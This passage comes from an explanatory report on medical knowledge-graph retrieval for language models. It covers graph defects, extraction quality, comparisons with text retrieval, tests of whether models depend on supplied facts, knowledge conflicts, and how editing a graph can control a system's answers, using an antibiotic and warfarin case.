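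*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) deliberately removes triples that questions depend on, at rates of 20 and 40 percent, and lets systems fill the gaps. It scores each restored triple on whether it matches the deleted one and, separately, on whether any passage supports it. Medicine needs both scores because a model can restore a triple correctly from parametric knowledge and leave the doctor with a fact that nobody can trace to a source. *MissDiag* (2026) adds that a lower score on an incomplete graph is hard to interpret, because it combines the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to the gap, and the scoring method. A system that reports a gap may score the same as one that guesses wrongly, even though reporting the gap is much safer.

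### Outdated triples

Large medical graphs copy most of their facts from other databases, and the copies go out of date as those databases change. Hao and colleagues found that the September 2019 release of SNOMED CT did not class phlebitis (vein inflammation) of the anterior tibial vein as phlebitis of the tibial vein, but the September 2023 release did. A graph built from the 2019 release still lacks this classification unless someone has rebuilt or patched it.

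Cortes, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality*, examined how the builders of 16 biomedical graphs, including PrimeKG, handle updates and versions. Only three graphs met all five criteria, even though partial compliance counted as a pass. Nine had clearly identified stable versions, and nine had earlier versions available with a record of the changes. The paper also cites a study of the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, in which a decade of revisions led to different interpretations of the same experiments. A doctor who sees a triple without a date or version cannot tell which state of knowledge it reflects.

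### True triples that lack their conditions

Nitrofurantoin treats cystitis, a bladder infection. The graph correctly contains the triple (nitrofurantoin, treats, cystitis), and any path that uses it is valid. Recommending the drug is still wrong for a cystitis patient whose creatinine clearance is 40 mL per minute, because the label sets a minimum of 60. Checking path validity won't reveal the mistake.

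The usual remedy is a qualifier, a condition attached to a triple. In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026), each relation is a record with six parts:

$$r=(e_s,\ell,e_t,Q,\pi,s)$$

The first three elements are the subject, the relation and the object. $Q$ holds the qualifiers, $\pi$ the provenance and $s$ a confidence score. The system was designed for engineering documents, where a relation may hold only in one operating mode, but a limit on kidney function is the same kind of condition.

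If the qualifier is a phrase, a person can read it but a program can't easily apply it. To be usable in a query, the limit has to be a number with a measure and a unit, and the patient's own result has to be available in the same form. Written as plain triples, the case looks like this:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| use 1 | involves drug | nitrofurantoin |
| use 1 | treats | cystitis |
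| use 1 | has source | DrugCentral label text |
| use 1 | requires | limit 1 |
| limit 1 | concerns | creatinine clearance |
| limit 1 | has minimum | 60 |
| limit 1 | has unit | mL/min |
| the patient | has result | result 1 |
| result 1 | concerns | creatinine clearance |
| result 1 | has value | 40 |
| result 1 | has unit | mL/min |
| result 1 | has date | today |

The first seven rows replace a single triple, and the last five come from the patient's record. A query can now compare 40 with 60 and exclude nitrofurantoin. If this patient also takes warfarin, the earlier interaction rule removes sulfamethoxazole as well, and the query should return an empty list.

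The wording of the query also affects which patients get a drug. If the query requires a kidney test result of at least 60, a patient who has had no kidney test gets no nitrofurantoin, but if it only excludes patients with a result below 60, the untested patient gets the drug.

The graph would grow only modestly. Rayeed and colleagues count 42,631 links between drugs and diseases in PrimeKG. Seven triples for each would add about 300,000, a small number next to the millions of links already there. Upkeep is the larger burden, because someone has to find each condition in a label, turn it into a number and check it again whenever the label changes. Many drugs, including nitrofurantoin, have several conditions.

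Diagnosis codes are a poor substitute for the patient's measurements. Du and colleagues examined 28,582 intensive care stays. In 29.9 percent, laboratory values showed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses while the patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. This shows how much the codes leave out, but it is not a rate of prescribing errors, given the doubts about PrimeKG's contraindications. The same team asked a model 70 questions about whether a drug was contraindicated for a particular participant in an Alzheimer's study. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.57 with only the participant's record, 0.55 with only the graph and 0.86 with both.

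A graph can also record facts too narrowly. PrimeKG lists some contraindications under a disease subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, when the source text refers to myasthenia gravis in general. Partly because of such mismatches, Rayeed and colleagues found fewer than 23 percent of a sample of PrimeKG's contraindications in the drugs' official US labels.

### Curated and extracted graphs

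Expert curation is the obvious way to prevent these defects, but it is slow and expensive. Daghir-Wojtkowiak and colleagues name manual labor and costly expert input as obstacles to building cancer graphs at scale. The guidelines that such graphs must follow also keep changing. In the case study for *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, a specialist with more than ten years' experience audited 58 of SNOMED CT's roughly 370,000 concepts by hand.

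Many builders have a language model extract triples from text, and the results can be good. Annotators checked 3,549 triples in *MEDAKA* (2025), a graph extracted from drug leaflets, and marked 96.6 percent correct, 2.5 percent partly correct and 0.9 percent wrong. If errors fall independently, a path of three such triples is fully correct about 90 percent of the time ($0.966^3\approx0.90$). A reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss the incomplete triples, which made up most of the faults.

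These figures cover only the triples that the model extracted, not the facts it missed. Abolhasani and colleagues measured coverage by asking a judge model whether facts from source articles could be confirmed from the extracted graph. Across five methods, the share confirmed ranged from 48.4 percent, for Microsoft's GraphRAG, to 95.1 percent. The top method scored well partly because it copied stretches of source text into its entity names, which preserves facts without really separating them. The researchers' own method reached 90.2 percent with very little copying. The articles were not specifically medical, so these percentages may not apply to clinical text.

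Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Worry About Quality* that the same types of extraction error recur across graphs built by different models. Some relations are too general, attached to the wrong entity or reversed in meaning. Other triples lose their qualifiers, or a link that connects two parts of a path is missing.

The choice of model used to extract the graph makes a large difference to the quality of the answers. With LightRAG, a popular graph retrieval system, the F1 score on one set of general-knowledge questions was 28.2 when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite built the graph and 4.8 when a very small Qwen model did. This is a problem for hospitals, because confidentiality rules may restrict them to models small enough to run on their own machines. Ma and colleagues propose checking at each step whether the graph points clearly to one candidate, and going back to the source text when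 it doesn't. They report that this makes answers less sensitive to the quality of the graph.

Builders also have to merge different names for the same thing. If "Bactrim" and "co-trimoxazole" remain separate entities, a path that starts from one can't use facts stored under the other. *Less is More* (2025) proves that, without any merging, graph retrieval does no better than ordinary retrieval.

The choice of source text can bias a graph before extraction starts. Rayeed and colleagues searched several kinds of text for the indications and contraindications of 574 drugs.

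| Text | Share of indications mentioned | Share of contraindications mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Complete US drug labels (472 of the drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

A graph extracted from articles and abstracts would therefore cover the uses of drugs better than their dangers. Drug labels don't have this bias, but anyone building a graph from them has to process the whole document, because the section headed "Contraindications" mentioned only 2.6 percent of the contraindications. The imbalance in articles and abstracts is one of the better arguments for using structured sources. PrimeKG takes its drug-disease links from DrugCentral, a curated database, and contains more than three times as many contraindications as indications.

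Extraction can also weaken provenance. In *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) graded systems by how precisely a reader can trace an answer to its source. Readers can usually trace an answer from standard text retrieval to a single paragraph, but most graph systems lead back to several because they merge what different papers report about an entity such as the gene APOE. In its global mode, Microsoft's GraphRAG answers from summaries of many sources, so a reader can trace an answer only to a cluster of papers. The researchers conclude that heavier processing often reduces traceability, but they judged the systems' designs and did not measure how often tracing fails. Builders can avoid much of the loss by storing the source passage with each triple, as Abolhasani and colleagues do.

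### Graph retrieval compared with text retrieval

Given these defects, it may be better to retrieve ordinary passages, when they are available, than to retrieve from a graph. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches with a test called GraphRAG-Bench. Its medical part is based on cancer treatment guidelines, and every system builds its index from the same text. The table gives accuracy in percent for plain text retrieval and for the best and worst of seven graph systems.

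| Medical task | Plain text retrieval | Best graph system | Worst graph system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a single fact | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Reasoning across several facts | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Summarizing | 65.8 | 67.9 | 41.9 |
| Open-ended writing | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

Graphs helped most where an answer had to combine scattered information, but the gain on multi-fact reasoning was only 3.4 points, and picking the best of seven systems for each task overstates the graphs' advantage. The choice among graph systems mattered more than the choice between graph and text. Token use varied even more widely. Plain retrieval used about 950 tokens per medical question, the graph system that used the fewest tokens about 1,020, and Microsoft's GraphRAG about 40,000 in local mode and 333,000 in global mode.

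Later work found a clearer advantage on harder questions. In *Structure Over Scale*, Saouda, Bale and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, which builds a small graph of causes and effects, on 375 epilepsy questions reviewed by two neurologists. About 80 percent of the questions need several steps of reasoning. Plain text retrieval scored 0.397 out of 1 for correctness and the new system about 0.61. LightRAG, which also uses a graph, scored only 0.334, so using a graph did not guarantee an improvement. On the medical part of GraphRAG-Bench, where about half the questions ask for a single fact, the new system's lead over plain retrieval shrank to between 6 and 7 points.

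The system in that paper normally uses its graph only as an index for finding passages, which supply the facts, and the answering model never sees the triples. With the passages, it scored 0.668 on the medical questions. When the researchers gave the model the triples and entity names instead, the score fell to 0.480, below the 0.608 for plain text retrieval. The result may not extend to PrimeKG, whose triples record more specific facts than links between broad causal variables, but it suggests that a triple should lead the reader to its source text and not replace it.

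Some of the benefit attributed to graphs may come from better sources. Rayeed and colleagues gave three small models passages from official drug labels instead of Wikipedia and PubMed text. Accuracy on questions about contraindications that the label mentioned rose from 40.0 to 55.8 percent, although no graph supplied any of the facts.

### Correcting an error once for everyone

Defenders of graphs can accept all this and reply that an error in a graph needs correcting only once, because after a curator fixes the entry on fondaparinux, every later query will use the new version. Saouda and colleagues make this case for their own graph. Most versions have only about 300 to 1,100 entities, so an expert could read them all, and corrections carry through to retrieval automatically. They acknowledge that they have not audited the graph link by link.

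The argument is strongest for a hospital that runs a single graph with a named owner. In a public graph, correcting an error takes more steps. Someone has to notice the error and have a way to report it, and only 7 of the 16 graphs that Cortes and colleagues reviewed had a public tracker for requests. The maintainers then have to act. Hao and colleagues found that 368 (45 percent) of the 812 missing links experts had confirmed in SNOMED CT releases from 2015 to 2022 had been repaired by September 2023. After a repair, the error remains in each copy of the graph until whoever holds it installs the new release.

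Rebuilding an extracted graph from the same text can bring back a triple that an expert had removed, unless the builders store corrections separately and reapply them. Curators are also limited to corrections that the graph's format can express. A graph without qualifiers can't record that nitrofurantoin should be avoided below a certain level of kidney function, so the curator must either leave "treats cystitis" in place for every patient or delete it for every patient.

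## Whether the model uses the facts it is given

The second and third premises, that the decisive facts reach the model and that the answer depends on them, need testing whenever a language model writes the final answer.

### How to measure dependence

An answer depends on a fact if removing or replacing the fact changes the answer. The dependence of a whole system is the share of questions for which this happens:

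$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a(q_i,G_i')\neq a(q_i,G_i)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $G_i$ is the set of facts supplied with question $q_i$, $G_i'$ is the same set with the decisive fact removed or replaced, and $a$ is the system's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Language models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester should also repeat each question unchanged to see how many answers differ by chance.

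Removing a fact from the graph and replacing it with a false one can give different results. Suppose a model can already state without the graph that sulfamethoxazole interacts with warfarin. If the triple (sulfamethoxazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) is removed, the model will probably still recommend nitrofurantoin for a patient on warfarin, so the removal test finds that the answer does not depend on the graph. If the triple is replaced with a false one, (nitrofurantoin, inhibits, CYP2C9), the same model might switch to sulfamethoxazole. Removal tests whether the model needed the graph, but a pharmacist who corrects entries cares mostly about whether an edit would take effect, which replacement tests.

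Accuracy is a poor substitute for such a test, as a hypothetical evaluation of 100 questions shows. A model answers 90 questions correctly without a graph and 94 with one. When the developers replace the decisive fact in every question with a false one, only 40 answers change to match. The model made only 6 mistakes with the correct graph, so it had answered at least 54 of the other 60 questions correctly without relying on the decisive fact in the graph. The developers could truthfully advertise 94 percent accuracy with a knowledge graph, but a pharmacist who corrected an entry could expect the answer to change accordingly in only 40 percent of cases.

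The four-point gain is also misleading in the opposite direction, because it makes the graph seem unimportant even though 40 answers depended on it. The model could answer at least 30 of those 40 without the graph, so correct facts did not raise its score on them, but a false fact would have made the answers wrong. The gain might also be due to chance. If the graph corrected four answers and spoiled none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight.

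### Right answers without the evidence

The second premise can be false without anyone noticing, because a model may answer correctly without receiving the facts that determine the answer. In *TRIAGE*, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) measured how often this happens in a small artificial test. They generated 96 questions about how entities in a graph are related, ran each through five retrieval methods, and had a small Mistral model write the answers.

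In 70 of the 480 runs, the software retrieved fewer than half of the entities named in the question. The retrieved subgraph held the full answer in only 44 percent of those runs, but the model answered 77 percent of them correctly. So in at least 33 percent of those runs, the model answered correctly although the subgraph was incomplete. When the software retrieved every entity in the question, the subgraph held the full answer in 98 percent of runs, 54 points more, but the model's accuracy was only 14 points higher, at 91 percent.

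The scoring exaggerates the effect somewhat, because an answer counted as right if it named any one of the expected entities, while the evidence counted as complete only if it contained all of them. Even so, judging by the answers alone would have made retrieval look much better than it was. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the retrieved evidence before looking at the answer.

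### Facts the model already knows

A public dispute over how much medicine general models know without retrieval began in June 2026, when Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues published a comparison of general and specialist AI in *Nature Medicine*. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*, they compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all since superseded, with two specialist tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on MedQA, on HealthBench (health questions with marking criteria written by physicians) and on 100 real questions from doctors. Three physicians rated each answer to the real questions without knowing which system had written it.

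OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, alleging that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product and had not disclosed this. Oermann stands by the results and the disclosures. UpToDate complained that nobody can reproduce the sample, since the researchers published only some of the 100 questions. Peer reviewers had already warned that general models may have been trained on the MedQA and HealthBench answers, so the researchers added the real questions. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence came out ahead, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

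Whoever is right, the study can't show what retrieval contributes, because it compares finished products that differ in their underlying models and how they present answers as well as in what they retrieve. A cleaner test gives the same model the same questions with and without a graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did this in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, published later the same month. They connected PrimeKG to four models in two ways. In the simple version, software found the entities closest to the question and put their neighboring triples in the prompt. In the agent version, GPT-4.1 wrote a database query, rewriting it up to twice if it failed, and the model being tested received the result. The table gives the percentage of MedQA questions each model answered correctly.

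| Model | No graph | Triples in the prompt | Agent with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

The largest change is a loss of 3.4 points. Each score is based on only 150 to 200 questions and has a margin of error of 4 to 7 points, so a real gain of a few points could have gone undetected. In a pilot with eight questions, the graph had raised weak models' scores by 25 points and lowered strong models' scores by 12.5, but this pattern did not appear in the larger sample.

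Mandarapu and Kunkunuru explain the result by saying that the models had already learned PrimeKG's facts in training. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, which had little room to improve, but it can't fully explain the result for GPT-4.1 nano, which got 29 percent of the questions wrong and gained almost nothing. PrimeKG may have lacked the facts this model needed, or the queries may have returned different ones. The queries returned something 82 percent of the time, but not necessarily the decisive fact. Some exam questions also require judgment, which a list of triples doesn't supply.

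The results were very different when the facts were new. The researchers invented a clinical graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms, and wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about it. Without the graph, the four models scored between 21 and 23 percent, about what guessing among four options would give. With it, they scored between 99 and 100 percent. A mixed test then put 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones in a single graph. On the invented facts, the models scored between 22 and 33 percent without the graph and 100 percent with it. On the textbook facts, all four scored 100 percent either way, so the graph could not improve their scores. The researchers had picked textbook facts that models reliably know.

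These are in effect removal tests, and they show that answers about unfamiliar facts depend on the graph, which is good evidence for the third premise in that case. For familiar facts, they show only that the models could do without the graph. Nobody replaced a textbook fact with a false one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have followed a correction.

The gains also do not show that the facts had to come from a graph. In another test, with 40 invented facts and 80 questions, putting the source passage straight into the prompt also gave 100 percent. The graph's advantage was that it halved the number of model calls. A model extracted each fact once and stored it with its source, and a plain database lookup then answered the repeat questions. A program that looked up answers without any language model also scored 100 percent on both parts of the mixed test.

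Models can also guess some new facts without being given them. The researchers asked about 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. The models matched the right drug to a condition about 84 percent of the time without the graph. Official drug names contain clues, such as the ending "-penem" for a family of antibiotics. The one drug that the models almost always missed was pivekimab sunirine, for a rare blood cancer, which they got right once in 12 tries.

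The models probably had clues other than the drugs' names. They chose tividenofusp alfa for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, 83 percent of the time, although nothing in the name points to that disease. Drugs go through years of published trials before approval, so the models' training data may have included information about this one. A hospital that wants to know whether its graph adds anything should test it with facts that have never been public, such as the hospital's own rules for choosing antibiotics.

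Both authors give addresses at samyama.ai, and the database they tested is called samyama-graph. The null result on PrimeKG is more credible because it goes against the interests of graph database vendors. The claim that graphs help on private data would suit a vendor, and so far its only support comes from tests on fictional medicine. The authors acknowledge that they have not tested a real private clinical graph. They also reran part of the *Nature Medicine* study and found that the study's HealthBench score of 88 must come from an easier subset, because even the ideal answers supplied with the full set score only about 47.

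### Missing, irrelevant and wrong facts

Medical studies provide little evidence on the effects of particular retrieval failures. The most systematic evidence comes from general-knowledge questions. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) ran 16 experiments totaling 30,841 trials, using 125 Wikidata questions and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each question came with a database query known to produce the right answer. Canedo used this query to build a subgraph of about 50 triples, containing the answer path (the triples that lead to the answer) and true facts about nearby entities. Answers were scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

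Under one instruction, the models had to answer using only the supplied facts and quote the triples they used. Under the other, they could combine the facts with their own knowledge.

| Facts in the prompt | Only supplied facts allowed | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

Removing the answer path severely hurt performance under either instruction. Canedo removed it by replacing the question's whole subgraph with one from an unrelated question, so the experiment measures the combined effect of missing and wrong facts. It does not show what happens when retrieval finds half of the path, which is probably common in practice.

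Irrelevant facts did almost no harm as long as the subgraph contained the path to the answer. Canedo kept the path and replaced all the surrounding triples with facts about an unrelated entity, which made about half of each subgraph irrelevant. F1 stayed at 0.58 in the four models tested. It barely changed on the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided, so the models were not using what they already knew to make up for the irrelevant facts. In another experiment, the path alone did no better than the path plus nearby facts. The only visible harm was to the citations, where the share of quoted triples that were in the subgraph fell from 91 to 89 percent.

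This suggests that a system that puts triples in the prompt should retrieve generously. In the warfarin case, 50 triples that include the one on CYP2C9 are better than ten that leave it out. The advice has limits, because Canedo tested at most 200 triples and added no facts chosen to mislead. A medical subgraph might contain an outdated contraindication for the drug in question, which is more dangerous than an unrelated fact about a university.

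A wrong subgraph did less damage when the models could use their own knowledge, but only on questions they could already answer. With the wrong subgraph, F1 was 0.551 on those questions and 0.006 on questions they could not answer unaided. A model hasn't learned a hospital's private facts, so it would have no knowledge of its own to fall back on if the subgraph were wrong.

Canedo warns that models do not detect a wrong subgraph, so hospitals and companies should control who can write to a graph as carefully as they control prompts. The scores alone don't establish that models miss the error, because F1 is 0 for both a wrong answer and a refusal. Canedo attributes the 0.005 under the strict instruction to models declining to answer. In a clinic, refusing to answer from irrelevant facts would be right.

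Canedo found that F1 was 0.068 lower on average when models were given a wrong subgraph than when they were given none, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the wrong subgraph. Canedo cautions that the two conditions used differently worded prompts, which could account for some or all of the average difference.

### Telling the model to use only the supplied facts

With no facts in the prompt, the strict instruction cut F1 from 0.299 to 0.035. The models could have answered many of the questions from parametric knowledge, but this single sentence in the prompt suppressed most of those answers. That is encouraging for anyone who wants every answer to come from checked entries. Think-on-Graph, by contrast, instructs the model to answer from parametric knowledge when the graph search fails.

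The strict instruction's effect on F1 when the facts are correct is still unknown. The strict prompt required a fixed answer format, the other prompt produced free text, and Canedo's scoring program parsed the two formats differently. With one setting of the program, the strict instruction lowered F1 by 0.045, and with another it raised F1 by 0.039. Both results were statistically significant but in opposite directions, so Canedo reports no single figure for the effect.

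The strict instruction also led to a false finding, which Canedo retracted, that graph facts interfered with harder reasoning. The original comparison gave the instruction only to models that had a subgraph, so models without one were free to answer from parametric knowledge. The graph therefore appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions needing three relations and by 0.338 on questions needing four. When both groups received the instruction, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 on three-relation questions and by 0.147 on four-relation questions, though the four-relation result rests on 12 questions and is inconclusive.

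The repaired comparison is fair, but its baseline is very easy to beat: a model that is given no facts and told not to use its own knowledge. Letting the models use their own knowledge in both conditions is closer to what a hospital needs to test. In that comparison, the graph raised F1 by 0.70 on questions needing one relation and by 0.23 on those needing two. It made no measurable difference at three relations and lowered F1 by 0.12 at four. The two conditions still differed in wording, and only 4 of the 12 hardest questions had their full answer in the subgraph.

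The large gain on one-relation questions qualifies the claim that public facts are redundant. Wikidata is public and was almost certainly in the training text, but the models could not recall many of its obscure facts. The same may be true of facts about rare diseases. A public fact is redundant only if the model can recall it when asked, and training on text that contains the fact doesn't guarantee that.

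Canedo's study also has no retriever, whereas real software has to find the answer path without knowing the answer. Even this favorable setup sometimes failed. The subgraph for a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt and Alex Salmond, because the software had linked the question to the wrong Alexander. The subgraph contained the complete answer for 92 of the 117 questions whose answers could appear in one. The easier and harder questions also came from different data sets, so differences between them may be unrelated to the number of relations.

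### When parametric knowledge and supplied facts disagree

A knowledge conflict occurs when the facts supplied to a model support a different answer from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Correcting a graph creates such a conflict whenever the model has learned the old version. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models follow the supplied facts or their parametric knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that these studies were testing different situations.

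The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put a false statement in front of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. When the models answered each question before seeing the false statement and could then revise, Claude followed it 85.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 percent. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate further, to between 6 and 71 percent depending on the model.

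These figures are far better for control than the invented 40 percent, but they also mean that a false triple, such as PrimeKG's entry against fondaparinux, could override a model's correct answer. A design that has the model draft its reasoning before it receives any triples may also make corrections less effective.

Once a model had committed to an answer, it was less likely to abandon it if the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement for 85 percent of the most obscure subjects but only 54 percent of the most popular ones, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. If the same is true in medicine, corrections will be least reliable when they contradict textbook knowledge, for instance when new evidence reverses a long-standing recommendation.

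A sentence that directly states the answer is also the easiest kind of fact to follow, whereas a model often has to combine a triple with others. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested this by changing one link in a small graph and asking questions that take two steps. Models either ignored the changed fact or applied it too widely, and neither different prompts nor further training corrected these mistakes. For example, if a pharmacist adds the triple (nitrofurantoin, inhibits, CYP2C9), the model has to combine it with what it knows about CYP2C9 and warfarin. It might keep recommending nitrofurantoin to patients on warfarin, or it might start warning against the drug in patients who take nothing that the enzyme breaks down.

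The wording of a prompt can strongly affect whether a model uses the facts it is given. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 open models that a country's capital was some other city, then asked for the capital. Larger models generally relied more on what they had learned in training. But in one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of answers based on learned knowledge by 95 percentage points. A dependence score measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the same system's behaviour after a small change to the prompt.

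Expanding the bare false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow it. Triples are also very bare statements, so sending the source passage along with a triple might make a correction more effective, although Fouilhé and colleagues did not test triples.

### What happens inside the model

A model processes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate after each layer which answer the model is most likely to give. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the answer learned in training and the one supplied in the input separated clearly only in the second half of the stack. They also cite earlier work by Li and colleagues on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads seem to promote the supplied fact and others the learned one, but they can switch roles when the conflict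 between the two facts changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore an unreliable way to control a model.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, went further and intervened. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's internal state as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. To strengthen a feature, they changed the state $h$ to

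$$h'=h+\alpha w$$

where $w$ is the direction that the feature represents and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They worked with questions on which three small open models had ignored a changed fact in the supplied text, and counted how often strengthening certain features made the models follow it.

A few features accounted for most of the effect. In Gemma 2 9B, where each layer has about 131,000 features, strengthening eight was more effective than strengthening any one of them alone. Across the three models, the method improved accuracy by 18 percent on average over the best earlier method, which strengthens many more features. Because the researchers changed the features and watched the answers change, the results are evidence that the features influence the answers and don't just correlate with them. The method is less useful as a tool for hospitals. The models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters,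 the features were less effective for one of them on one of the two data sets, and the method needs access to internal states that customers of commercial models don't have.

Models also fail to use a graph for reasons other than conflict. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) links wrong answers to relying too heavily on the triples along the shortest path and to a weak match between the model's internal state and the retrieved facts. A detector based on these two patterns caught such errors better than detectors based on the model's confidence. However, the study shows only that the patterns accompany errors, and nobody has yet shown that correcting them would make a model use a graph properly.

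### The Knowledge Grounded Rate

A swap test needs a second run for every question and someone to write plausible false facts. A cheaper alternative is to record how the system arrived at each answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, propose a score of this kind, the Knowledge Grounded Rate:

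$$\text{KGR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 if operations on the graph produced the answer, 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and the model chose among them using its own knowledge, and 0 if the model answered from parametric knowledge alone.

Systems with similar accuracy can have very different Knowledge Grounded Rates. With GPT-4.1 mini on Complex WebQuestions, step-by-step prompting without a graph reached an F1 of 35.2 percent and a Knowledge Grounded Rate of 0. Think-on-Graph's F1 was slightly higher, at 41.2 percent, but its Knowledge Grounded Rate was 30.3 percent. The system built by Liu and colleagues reached an F1 of 57.8 percent and a Knowledge Grounded Rate of 69.1 percent. It turns conditions in the question, such as a director's nationality, into database queries, whereas Think-on-Graph often leaves them to the model.

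But the rate is calculated without removing or replacing any facts, so it doesn't measure whether the answer depends on them. For instance, the warfarin query without its enzyme condition returns both antibiotics. This answer gets the full weight of 1, although it would be the same without the triple on sulfamethoxazole and CYP2C9. A model that reads triples in its prompt and follows nearly every correction to them could score lower, because it writes the final answer itself.

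The half weight also makes the result ambiguous. A rate of 69.1 percent could mean that the graph fully produced 69 percent of the answers and contributed nothing to the rest, or that it fully produced 38 percent and supplied candidates for all the others. A hospital would want to know which, because in the second case the model's own knowledge influences most answers.

Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by F1 to get a combined score, Faithful-F1. Because both numbers are averages, their product doesn't measure whether the grounded answers are the correct ones. A system that scores 50 percent on each has a Faithful-F1 of 25 percent, even if all its correct answers come from parametric knowledge rather than the graph.

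## What control means and how far it reaches

Controllability is the degree to which people can predictably restrict, revise or withhold a system's answers. It consists of four abilities that a hospital can test separately.

One invented case tests them all. A regulator withdraws nitrofurantoin's approval for urinary tract infections, and a hospital pharmacist deletes the triple (nitrofurantoin, treats, urinary tract infection) from the seven-triple graph. The next morning, a doctor asks which of the two antibiotics to give a patient on warfarin. The right answer is now neither, because nitrofurantoin is no longer approved for the infection and sulfamethoxazole is still ruled out by its interaction with warfarin.

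| Ability | Meaning | Test after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The system cannot assert what the graph does not license | Ask for a treatment in many different wordings. No answer may state that nitrofurantoin treats the infection. |
| Revision | Editing a fact changes the answers that rest on it and no others | Compare answers from before and after. Recommendations of nitrofurantoin should change, and answers about warfarin and bleeding should not. |
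| Abstention | The system declines when the graph is silent | Ask which antibiotic to give. The system should report that it has no suitable one. |
| Screening | Software checks answers against the graph before release | Submit a draft that recommends nitrofurantoin and see whether the check stops it. |

A system can pass the test for revision but fail the tests for restriction and abstention. For example, a model that reads triples in its prompt might drop nitrofurantoin, as the pharmacist intended, and then recommend fosfomycin, an antibiotic that the graph doesn't mention.

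Developers can add screening to any of the five ways of connecting a graph to a model, but the other three abilities depend on which one they use.

| Connection | Restriction | Revision | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples in the prompt | By instruction only | From the next question, if the model follows the new facts | The model decides |
| Exploring agent | Covers the steps of the search, not the answer | From the next search, with the same proviso | The model decides |
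| Executed query | Covers the result | From the next query | An empty result |
| Restricted decoding | Covers the path, not the answer | Once the software rebuilds its tree of permitted paths | None built in |
| Training on paths | None | Only by retraining | Only as a trained habit |

### Restriction

An executed query restricts the output most, because a database can return only stored data or results computed from that data. If no language model rewrites the result, a query for drugs that treat the infection can't return nitrofurantoin after the deletion, however the doctor phrases the question.

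This kind of control limits a system to a narrow range of questions. The seven triples contain nothing about how long to treat the infection or whether a patient on warfarin should worry about a nosebleed. The system built by Nasir and colleagues is narrower than most. It answers five fixed families of questions about company shares, and its designers included only terms, data fields and rules that at least one of the five needed. A hospital could do something similar for antibiotics. A pharmacist would write the query once, with blanks for the infection and the patient's other drugs, and the model would only fill in the blanks. The query would then always include the condition about enzymes, which a model that writes each query itself, as in *SPARQL-LLM*, might leave out. But a doctor whose question didn't fit the query would get no answer.

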